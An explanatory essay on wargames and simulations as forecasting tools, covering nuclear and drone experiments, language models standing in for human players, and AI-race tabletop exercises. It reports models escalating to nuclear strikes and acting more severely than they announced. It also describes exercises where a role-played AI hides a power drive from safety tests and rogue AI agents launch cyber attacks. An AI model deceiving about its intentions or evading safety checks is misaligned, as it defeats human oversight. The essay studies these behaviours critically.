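In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) kept the opponents and used fixed rules instead of umpires. In their online game, SIGNAL, three players compete over five rounds to build towns and bases, gather resources and avoid losing territory. Two players have nuclear weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely, because leaders find them easier to use, or less likely, because they make threats more believable.

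The researchers analysed 425 games with 1,275 players. In 209 games, the two nuclear players had only high-yield weapons. In the other 216, they also had low-yield weapons and weapons designed to disable electronics. Based on the published figures, players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games in both groups. The additional weapons could still have an effect, because the data are consistent with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds of nuclear use to a 50% increase.

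Some players may have used nuclear weapons in the last round because nobody could retaliate afterwards. Excluding that round, the rates of nuclear use were about 61% when players had only high-yield weapons and 66% when they also had lower-yield ones, a difference that could still be due to chance.

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people on the question, using written scenarios that resembled the game. This time, about 33% of respondents with only high-yield weapons recommended some nuclear use, compared with 64% of those with all three types. But respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with smaller weapons had more nuclear actions to choose from. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, the figures were about 9% and 15%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

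A researcher who had run only the survey might have warned governments that smaller weapons make nuclear war much more likely, but the game showed no clear effect. Both methods used random assignment, so we can't use that to judge which comes closer to how real governments behave.

### Drones and crewed aircraft

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, chose expert players over a large sample. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to respond to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams the aircraft was a drone, and for the other three it was a crewed plane whose four occupants had all died.

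All three teams that lost a crewed plane recommended military strikes, and none of the four teams that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a very small sample, but if the type of aircraft made no difference, the three teams that recommended strikes would all be the ones that lost a crewed plane only 1 time in 35.

Note-takers recorded the discussions, which helped to test the reasons behind the decisions. One team that had lost a Predator drone agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". But Lin-Greenberg's theory predicted the drone teams' decisions better than their reasoning. They worried more about looking weak than he had expected, and they proposed measures such as fighter escorts for future flights.

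The teams' decisions did not show whether players were reacting to the crew's deaths or just to the loss of a plane with a crew, so Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers and varied what happened to the pilot. On average, officers supported a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

### From the game to a real crisis

If there are enough games, randomly assigning players in these experiments gives good evidence of whether a feature, such as a cyber weapon or a crew, changes what players do. Claiming that the feature would also change what a government does in a real crisis requires other evidence.

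We clearly can't use the games to estimate how often governments would use nuclear weapons. Players used them in about 73% of SIGNAL games but only 9% of games in Schneider and colleagues' second scenario, and no government has used them in war since 1945. RAND's two Cold War Games had differed in the same way.

The difference between two versions of a game may be a better guide than the rate in either version. If players are too aggressive by the same amount in both, the error cancels out, but not if the feature that differs between them affects players and real leaders differently. For example, players may call for revenge after imaginary deaths because they think officers are supposed to. A game can also get the direction of a difference right but its size wrong, as Geller's role-play of the Milgram experiment did.

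Two real shootdowns allow a rough check of the drone games' results. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The difference in Russia's responses fits the results, but both shootdowns happened before Lin-Greenberg ran the games in 2017, so they may have helped to inspire the theory.

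A better test came on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone. That day Lin-Greenberg (2019) argued in *Foreign Policy* that drones give leaders a way to de-escalate. The United States responded with a cyber attack instead of air strikes, and President Donald Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board the drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the lack of a crew with preventing a wider war. Trump wrote the next day that he had stopped a strike only ten minutes beforehand because it was out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

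The games did worse on crewed aircraft. Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba in October 1962, killing its pilot, and North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans. The United States came close to striking the missile sites in Cuba and mobilised a large force against North Korea, but launched no retaliatory strike either time. A forecaster who relied on the three crewed-plane teams would have been wrong in both cases. Presidents made those decisions, whereas Lin-Greenberg's players were military planners advising a commander. Losing a crew may therefore provoke a stronger response, as it did in the games, but the games may be a poor guide to how strong that response will be.

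Claims about deterrence are much harder to check against history because, when no attack follows a threat, an outsider can't tell whether the other side ever meant to attack. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes Tantalus, a successor to SIGNAL in which each player chooses an action, sees any threats from the others, and can then change the plan. The game therefore records whether a player meant to attack before seeing a threat. In 394 games with 1,090 players, threats stopped planned cyber attacks about as often as planned conventional attacks, although players made far fewer threats against cyber attacks.

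Players chose when to make threats, so the threats behind this result were not randomly assigned. Players may, for example, have mainly threatened opponents they thought would back down. Booth and Reddie accept that policymakers might behave differently, but argue that to some extent the alternative is "no data at all". That is a good reason to run such games, but it does not make their results more accurate.

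### Experts, officers and students

One way to investigate whether players' behaviour predicts that of governments is to compare the choices of different kinds of players. Levine, at RAND, had dismissed players as "ersatz people", but using stand-ins would matter less if people with very different backgrounds made the same choices.

*Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises* (Mandel 1977) compared professional games at RAND and MIT with student games at Yale. The Yale students replayed a 1975 CIA game about islands that China and Vietnam both claimed. Experts and non-experts at Yale produced similar results, and both resembled the professional games. Mandel concluded that valid conclusions may not always require professional players. But the Yale "experts" were also students, and Mandel studied how teams made decisions and saw one another, not whether they chose what real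 governments would choose.

In SIGNAL, games with more players who had worked in national security were not clearly more or less likely to involve nuclear weapons. But each additional player with this background raised the odds that someone used a high-yield weapon by about 40%. Reddie and Goldblum tested many such relationships, so this one may be a coincidence.

In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Schneider said that expertise matters more in technical or tactical games than in games of "big strategy", which many undergraduates play much as officials do. But players' backgrounds sometimes mattered in strategy games too. In one game, South American officers were more likely than NATO players to attack an opponent's nuclear forces early. Schneider suggests the reason is that NATO officers have discussed the dangers of doing so for fifty years. An American student might therefore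 be a reasonable substitute for an American official but a poor one for a foreign general.

Some professional designers insist on expert players. In *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming*, Lytwyn (2017) argues that teams must include people who understand the military doctrine of the country they play, because otherwise the analyst will struggle to defend the findings. This argument is about persuading the game's sponsor, and Lytwyn offers no evidence that expert teams predict better.

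Even if experts and students made exactly the same choices, both could still differ from real leaders, just as mock jurors of every kind could differ from real juries. The same is true of language models, which researchers have also used as players in these games.

### Can an explanation avoid making a prediction?

Schneider argues in the Hoover Institution's explainer that wargames "do not predict what will happen in conflict or crisis" but can show why and how an outcome came about. Lin-Greenberg also writes that wargames "are not predictive". But explanation and prediction are hard to separate this sharply.

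Suppose some teams in the cyber game used nuclear weapons because the cyber weapon had made them overconfident. Then fewer of them would have done so without it, and a comparison with the teams that didn't have the weapon tests this conditional prediction. The explanation is useful to a government only if leaders outside the game are also more likely to attack an opponent's nuclear forces when they have such a weapon. Otherwise, it explains only what 115 teams did in a three-hour exercise.

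Schneider and colleagues do make such predictions. They write that a highly effective cyber weapon could make attacks on nuclear forces more likely, and they advise governments to build command networks with fewer central hubs so that attackers are less confident. The advice works only if real attackers respond to uncertainty as the players did. Schneider (2026) likewise argues that highly centralised command networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. In the interview, Schneider described the SIGMA games as "games that predicted the future".

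A narrower version of Schneider's position is easier to defend. A game can't forecast whether a crisis will happen or how it will end, and the 21% rate of nuclear use is not an estimate of what governments would do. Someone can accept this and still claim that a cyber weapon raises the risk. It is also consistent to treat the explanation as a hypothesis, as Averch and Lavin did with their games at RAND, and wait for outside evidence before advising anyone to act on it.

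A cautiously worded claim can still be a prediction, though a less obvious one. If a government had such a cyber weapon in a crisis and held back, this would not contradict the claim that the weapon "could" make an attack more likely. Researchers could make the claim easier to test by stating how large they expect the effect to be and which cases would count against it.

This is already feasible for drones. Researchers could list every military aircraft that one state has shot down in a dispute with another since 2000, and ask people who don't know the theory to rate how strongly the state that lost the aircraft responded, from silence to air strikes. If states responded no more strongly to the loss of crewed aircraft than to the loss of drones in similar disputes, that would count against Lin-Greenberg's explanation. Schneider and colleagues can't run the same test, because no comparable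 set of cases exists for cyber attacks on nuclear command.

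## Language models playing people, and people playing AI systems

Experiments with wargames need dozens of teams, and experts are hard to recruit, so researchers have begun to let language models play the human roles. Other designers do the opposite and have people act out a future with very powerful AI systems. Both approaches raise the problem Levine had in mind when he called players "ersatz people", which is that a stand-in is useful for forecasting only if it makes the choices that the party it represents would make.

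### Simulated experts in a crisis over Taiwan

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same wargame to national security experts and to three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The latest version of the paper reports 214 experts in 48 teams, while the conference version of October 2024 reports 107. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the comparison is unusually detailed.

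Players advised the US president during a stand-off between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they chose a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to respond to a China that was either escalating or trying to keep things as they were. The two moves offered 21 possible actions. In the simulated games, a single model wrote a six-person team's conversation and then the team's decisions. Each version of the instructions was used for 80 games.

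GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. "About as often" means the difference was not statistically significant, a standard that is easy to meet with so few human teams. If half the expert teams chose an action, the simulated teams' rate could be anywhere from roughly a third to two-thirds and still count as a match. The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels.

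The ranking changes if we look at what affected the players' decisions. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's stance. Only China's stance clearly affected the decisions of the experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. This is encouraging for anyone who uses models to compare two versions of a game, but a model that ignored the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training would also have matched the experts on both.

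The models did badly at representing particular people. Describing every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to any model's decisions. The simulated players also made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when the instructions told them to. In the Panalba role-plays, meeting as a board seems to have changed what people decided, so a simulated meeting without real argument may leave out an important influence on decisions.

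### Six newer models and four crises

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models with graduate students in four simulations: three international crises, over the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one government or organisation and made an economic, a security and a political choice. In the international crises, they heard the results and chose again. The table gives the percentage of choices on which each model picked the same action as the students.

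| Model | First round (63 choices) | Second round (45 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 26 |
| Mistral 3 | 48 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32 | 27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 25 | 23 |

Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. Four of the models clearly beat that in the first round, but none did in the second.

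This comparison doesn't measure how often two groups of students playing the same country would make the same choices. If they would agree on only half, then 54% is about as high as any stand-in could score. Running each simulation with several student groups would show how often they agree.

The fall in the second round may also have occurred because the model chose without seeing the first round's results. Under the published instructions, one model chooses for every country in both rounds at once, whereas the students discussed the first round's results before choosing again.

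Neither experiment used models the way Armstrong and Green used people. When one model writes every part, no separate opponent can turn down an offer or misread a signal, so the exercise is closer to role thinking, which barely helped human forecasters. Giving each party its own model would be closer to simulated interaction, and researchers have built games of that kind too.

In Solopova and colleagues' study, about a third of the models' explanations appealed mainly to stability and avoiding escalation, and few used openly adversarial reasoning. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a NATO wargame about the Arctic, similarly found that an AI adversary could behave too rationally and give too little weight to leaders' psychology and domestic politics. But adding psychology can make a forecast worse. In the spring 2022 game about Ukraine, the generals' advice was closer to what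 Russia did than the orders from the person playing Putin.

### Playing worse than people, or better

Games with simple rules make it easier to see how the models' choices differ from people's. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) held tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing limited resources. Two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. No single plan beats all others, so playing well depends on guessing what other players will do. For example, an even split loses to a plan that gives up one state and adds a trip or two to each of the rest, but that plan loses to others.

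In the largest tournament, 207 plans from people faced 207 plans from 26 models, and every plan played every other. People took all the top ten places. The models' plans were also much more alike. About 85% of their numbers ended in 0, 1 or 2, and 27% of their plans split the trips almost evenly, with only one state getting more than 11, compared with 7% of the human plans. Nearly half the human plans concentrated on five states, the most successful pattern across the tournaments, compared with 19% of the models' plans.

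Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people outperform language models in this game, but the models' scores varied widely. Every match was worth one point in total, so the published scores imply that people averaged about 238 points and models about 175. Four models scored clearly above the human average: Gemini 2.5 Pro (294), Grok 4 (291), GPT-5 (277) and o3 (268). The three lowest-ranked models scored below 80. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

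A model that plays better than people is also a poor stand-in for them. An insurer who wants to predict what Belmar's ministers will do needs a player who makes the same mistakes the ministers would.

### Averages that match while individual choices do not

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether models reproduce both the average and the range of human choices. One of Teo's two games was the "beauty contest", in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to average 50 should say 33, one who expects the others to say 33 should say 22, and repeating this reasoning endlessly leads to zero. In economics, a player's "level" is the number of these steps they take.

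In the classic human experiment, guesses averaged about 37. Many people guessed between 22 and 33, and a smaller group guessed around 50 or higher. A simulated player who always guessed 37 would match the average but play like very few of the actual participants.

Teo found much the same behaviour in six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of small models, though their fixed answers were not always near the human average. Each size concentrated its guesses on one or two numbers. The largest answered 44.4 almost every time, even at a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. Raising the temperature spreads a model's answers around its usual choice, but it doesn't add the other kinds of reasoning found in a group of people.

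Teo's other game tested whether players adjust over time. Four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off but the group as a whole 0.6 better off. People usually start by contributing about half and then give less as they see others holding back. In the human data Teo used, contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Even when the instructions identified the last round, in which holding back has no later consequences, the largest model nearly always gave its usual amount.

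These models are small, and Teo accepts that larger ones may behave differently. Teo cites one study in which more advanced models did stop cooperating in the last round, and another in which they guessed about 18 in the beauty contest. That guess is further below the human average than the 44 guessed by Teo's largest model is above it. More capable models can therefore still differ from people, but in a different way.

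Simulated opinions also vary too little. *Green Bots versus Red Bots* (Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues, 2026) found that models playing supporters of political parties got the parties' broad positions right but understated how much supporters of the same party differ.

Too little variation is a serious problem for forecasting. Suppose the Tern Bank dispute has a 60% chance of ending in escorts and a 30% chance of ending in an agreement. A model that leans towards escorts might produce them in all of 100 runs. The insurer would identify the most likely outcome but wrongly conclude that an agreement was almost impossible. Running one model 100 times is more like asking one person 100 times than holding 100 independent human sessions. At least one of those sessions would almost certainly end in an agreement.

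Mixing different models and settings can make the spread of simulated players' behaviour more like that of humans. When Teo pooled several versions of the simulated players, a measure of spread rose from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. But a pool can match the overall human spread and still vary in the wrong places, so the organiser would still need human data to check it.

The results can also depend on details that should not matter. Teo's 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 1 in the beauty contest when run at low numerical precision, and between 39 and 45 at higher precision. In the Taiwan game, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. The top priority was protecting American lives, which may explain the change. The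 models also made more aggressive choices when asked to write out a discussion first than when asked for a decision directly.

People respond to wording too, as Mixon showed by varying his descriptions of Milgram's experiment, so a model that responded to wording as people do would be a better stand-in for them. Forecasters have a problem when a change in wording that would hardly affect real ministers reverses a model's decision, because they then have to choose a wording without knowing which one is right.

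### Testing models on decisions that really happened

All these studies compare models with other players. A model that perfectly copied the 214 experts' decisions would forecast a Taiwan crisis only as well as the experts would, and nobody knows how accurate they are. The direct test would be to have models act out real conflicts and then compare their decisions with the ones actually made, as Green did with students.

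No published study appears to have done this with Green's conflicts. The nearest equivalent is *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023). According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), it simulated past conflicts such as the two world wars with language models as the players. The Hermanns tried something similar with students in the 1960s. But language models are trained on accounts of how these wars began and ended, so a match between the simulation and history is very weak evidence that the method could forecast a new war.

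*Frontier Autolab* (2026), a study in which models run simulated companies through fifty years of technological change, lists three ways in which a test on past events can go wrong:

- The test questions or their answers may be in the model's training data.
- The date at which the model's knowledge ends may be uncertain, so an event that seems safely recent may not be.
- Knowledge of later events may influence a decision that the model is supposed to make from an earlier point of view.

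Even a little of this knowledge could spoil a comparison with role-play. Suppose a model recognised 47% of Green's conflicts and gave the known answer for those, then guessed at random on the rest, with a 28% chance of being right each time. It would score about 62%, the same as role-play, without any ability to forecast a new conflict.

Training data that includes the outcome could also lower a model's score. A model trained on accounts of how badly the Philco plan turned out might portray the supermarket managers as rejecting it, although the real managers accepted.

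Researchers can search a model's writing for signs of leaked knowledge, but finding none doesn't prove that nothing leaked, because a model can use what it knows about an experiment without mentioning it. *Machine Spirits* (2026) had models take part in a market experiment that economists had previously run with people. A search of 1,800 explanations written by the model o3 found the name of one of the original researchers, Hommes, and references to "previous experiments". Most of the suspicious words appeared only once or twice.

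Changing the facts of a case is a stronger check for memorised answers. Suppose the Philco briefing made the supermarket pay the entire discount instead of part of it. Most real managers would presumably refuse. If the managers played by a model still accepted as often as before, the model would probably be recalling the original case. This check can't measure accuracy, because nobody knows what real managers would have done under the new terms.

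The cleanest solution is to use unresolved conflicts and record the models' decisions before the real parties act. Solopova and colleagues set their international scenarios between autumn 2025 and early 2026. Where governments have since faced the same choices, a researcher could score the students and the models against what the governments did.

### Who plays the AI?

In games about the future of AI, people usually play the governments and companies that build or regulate it. In many of these games nobody plays the AI itself.

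Intelligence Rising is the best documented of these games. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Typically, two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies. A session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyber attack, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep some choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and when a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, dice determine whether the system is safe.

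Races between companies were common, and governments usually reacted late. In the few games where players agreed to slow AI development or pursue it jointly, at least one party usually broke the agreement. The Chinese government and Chinese company teams often acted as one side, although the rules treated them as separate.

Some of these results come partly from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. Rubel criticised a naval game for the same reason. The design may also have given some players the idea of defecting, because after a treaty the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply or try to defect.

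The players were also far from a random sample of officials. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk, and at least 39 of the 43 included some people with expert knowledge of AI. The four games for AI companies deserve more weight as forecasts of what companies would do, because evidence from hiring suggests that role-play predicts behaviour better when people play themselves.

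Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their conclusions from three facilitators, who had also helped to design the game and write the article. The facilitators had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. The games were mainly for teaching, and the procedure did not include recording dated forecasts and scoring them later. Some of the patterns could be turned into forecasts. For example, a facilitator could predict that if the United States and China sign an agreement to slow AI development, at least one will be caught breaking it within two years. That prediction could not be tested unless the two countries signed such an agreement.

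In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants act as the senior officials who advise the US president. In one scenario, AI agents outside anyone's control have launched a global cyber attack, and the players recommend a response. The players saw identifying who was behind the attack as a central problem. The exercise may offer some evidence of how officials would respond, but the scenario's writers decided in advance that the AI agents would attack, so the attack is a premise rather than a prediction, like the German invasion in the British game of 1905.

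The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise in which a player acts as the AI. In one version, that player draws the AI's goals from a set that includes goals its developers intended, goals they did not intend, and mixtures of the two. The game starts about nine months before AI systems far surpass people.

In one session, a cautious US government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the human side won easily. In another, China was the cautious power but had little to offer the US government and a leading American company, neither of which shared its worries, and the AI side won easily. The player had given the AI a strong drive for power, limited by some ethical rules. The companies' safety tests missed this because they checked for blatant misbehaviour, which the AI would have avoided anyway.

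The contrast suggests that it matters which country wants a pause, but two sessions can't establish this. The players and the AI's goals may also have differed between the sessions, and one of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly. The outcomes also depended heavily on how persuasive the AI was. The players and organisers had to guess at this, because nobody can measure systems that haven't been built, and one player later doubted that real systems would be so persuasive.

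*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. It gives dates, so readers can compare it with events. But it also drew on feedback from more than 100 people and went through several rewrites, so a correct or incorrect date is only weak evidence about the games' accuracy. To test the games, the organisers would have to publish what each session implied before combining it with anything else.

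Green's results give little reason to trust forecasts made by having a person play an AI system. Students could forecast what nurses and managers would do without closely resembling them, perhaps because most people respond to pressure, offers and insults in similar ways. An AI system may respond differently. It can run as thousands of copies, work far faster than a person and follow written instructions in ways no employee would. A role card can describe these features, but the player still has to imagine having them, as in role thinking.

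Organisers can test how well people portray present-day AI systems. They could give the same role card and list of options to 50 people playing a system and to the system itself, then compare the choices. If people misjudge a system that exists, their portrayal of a more advanced one deserves even less trust. If they do well, that would be some evidence in favour of such games, although the system may behave differently in a fictional situation than in real work.

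## Simulations in which AI agents deal with one another

A language model that plays a general stands in for a person, but a simulation of how AI agents will treat one another can use the systems whose behaviour someone wants to predict. In Teo's shared-pot game, for example, the models were poor substitutes for people, but their play showed directly how they share money. Levine's complaint about "ersatz people" is therefore much weaker here, though his complaint about "ersatz history" still applies because someone has to invent the situation, the options and the consequences.

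### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

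The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for mineral deposits and a plot to overthrow the player's government. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about. Every turn followed the same order:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's honesty and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
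3. It announced an intended action and chose a real one, which could be different. Neither side saw the other's choices until both had committed.
4. The program revealed both actions, moved territory towards the side that had taken the more aggressive one, and reduced both sides' forces.
5. Any action involving nuclear weapons, even a warning, had a 5–15% chance of an accident that pushed it one to three steps higher. Only the side responsible knew that it was an accident.

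A side won outright once it was five points ahead on territory. If neither side did this, the one with more territory at the end won.

The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven were hostile but not nuclear, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The other ten ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to destroying the opponent's capital and cities. The models were given a description of each action but not the numbers Payne used to rank the actions.

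In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side escalated to the level of a limited nuclear strike, and in 16, at least one side threatened the opponent's cities. The table shows how far each model escalated, counting both sides when a model played itself, and how often it beat the other models.

| Model | Reached nuclear use | Reached threats against cities | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
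|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The figures for nuclear use are too high, though probably only slightly. They count every action ranked at or above a limited strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are only threats, but Payne mentions just three cases of such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The figures also include accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began as lesser actions that an accident raised to the top of the ranking. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according to the briefing, whoever struck first would probably survive.

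The models' announcements did not reliably predict their next actions. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once it was using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, it usually went further than it had announced. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made opponents back down. Opponents became less aggressive after 25% of all nuclear actions, and after 18% of those at least as severe as a limited strike.

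GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. In one of the games with a deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on its threats. On that turn GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, and an accident escalated them into all-out war.

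Judged only on the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 would have looked the safest of the three. As Payne acknowledges, we can't be sure that the deadline caused the change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of which threatened the player with destruction. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two explanations. The models' overall rates are also hard to compare, because Gemini played ten of its 14 sides under a deadline and Claude only six.

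### Why no model gave ground

In roughly 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions. The closest they came was returning their forces to the starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

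A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded aggression. Territory moved towards the more aggressive side, so a side that made a concession lost ground to any opponent that conceded less. Surrender ended the game in defeat, and the rules did not let the two sides reach a settlement. The models did not know the formula, but they saw the results every turn and could have worked out that restraint put them at a disadvantage.

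The scenarios pushed in the same direction. In the alliance test, the player's allies had said they would reconsider their security ties if the player backed down. According to the first-strike scenario, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". No scenario described anything a leader might gain from compromise.

Under these rules, a model trying only to win would behave the same way as a model that would never compromise in any dispute. To tell them apart, Payne could add a rule that if both sides concede on the same turn, the game ends and each scores half a win. A player about to lose would then have a good reason to offer a concession. If the models still never offered one, that would be much stronger evidence about their dispositions.

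The role descriptions may also explain part of what Payne calls the models' "personalities". He nicknames Gemini "The Madman" because it often described its unpredictability as a tool. But the briefing for one of the two leaders already called him unpredictable and described his decision style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini repeated about itself. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own pattern of behaviour. This is a good reason to think the models themselves differed, but it doesn't show how much of any one model's aggression came from the role.

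### Evidence about models or about leaders

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an article in the defence publication *War on the Rocks*, that people misread such results when they treat them as evidence about human crises. They say that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, and that games between language models provide data only on language models. Reddie is one of the researchers behind the SIGNAL game.

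This objection counts against some of Payne's conclusions. He argues that the games support Schelling's ideas about commitment and other theories of how states behave in a crisis. But the models were probably trained on those theories, or on much writing based on them. When Claude reasons about the "escalation ladder", it may be repeating what strategists have written, which is no evidence that the strategists were right about governments. Payne says that models must be calibrated against human reasoning before anyone uses them to study strategy, but no people played his game.

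The lack of human players also makes the rate of nuclear use hard to interpret. Payne contrasts it with the record of real governments since 1945. But people also used nuclear weapons in most SIGNAL games, so a high rate may be due as much to the game setting as to the models. Having people play Payne's scenarios under the same rules would show how much of the rate is due to the models.

Even if the objection holds, the games are still evidence about the models themselves, as Panda and Reddie accept. A defence ministry considering a model as an adviser needs to know whether the model's advice changes as a deadline approaches, whether or not a human leader would react the same way.

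Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on this material would learn a distorted picture. This explanation is plausible, but it can't account for why GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved so differently without a deadline, since both presumably learned from much the same writing. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from later training that rewards the answers human raters prefer, though he can't check this from outside the company.

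### Changing the instructions

Weaker models had shown a tendency to escalate two years earlier. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) created eight countries that dealt with one another for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios: one that began with an invasion, one with a cyber attack, and a "neutral" one with no opening event.

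Each action scored from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear strike. Every model's average score rose from the start to the end of every scenario, although most of the increases were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 had the largest increase, from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario. GPT-4 took no violent action in that scenario. About 7% of all actions by GPT-4-Base, a version not trained to give answers people prefer, were nuclear strikes.

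Later work has also found large differences between models. In the 90 simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5.

Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario was not very neutral, because it described one country, Orange, as wanting to regain its historic borders "by all available means, including military interventions". When the researchers removed the countries' goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. Most of their other changes to the instructions made little difference, and none significantly changed a model's average score.

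Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, found much larger effects. They repeated the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, which they chose because it had little safety training and so should be hard to restrain. They changed either the temperature or the instruction about what the model should write in its private notes before acting, and ran each version ten times.

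| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Notes on balancing goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Notes on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Asking for notes on de-escalation eliminated nuclear strikes, which were already rare.

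Lowering the temperature makes a model pick its most likely choices more often. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of writing one word and a 10% chance of writing another. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which leaves the second word with a chance of about 1%. If a model rarely chooses violent actions, a low temperature removes most of them. But if a model's usual choice were to attack, the same setting would make it attack more consistently.

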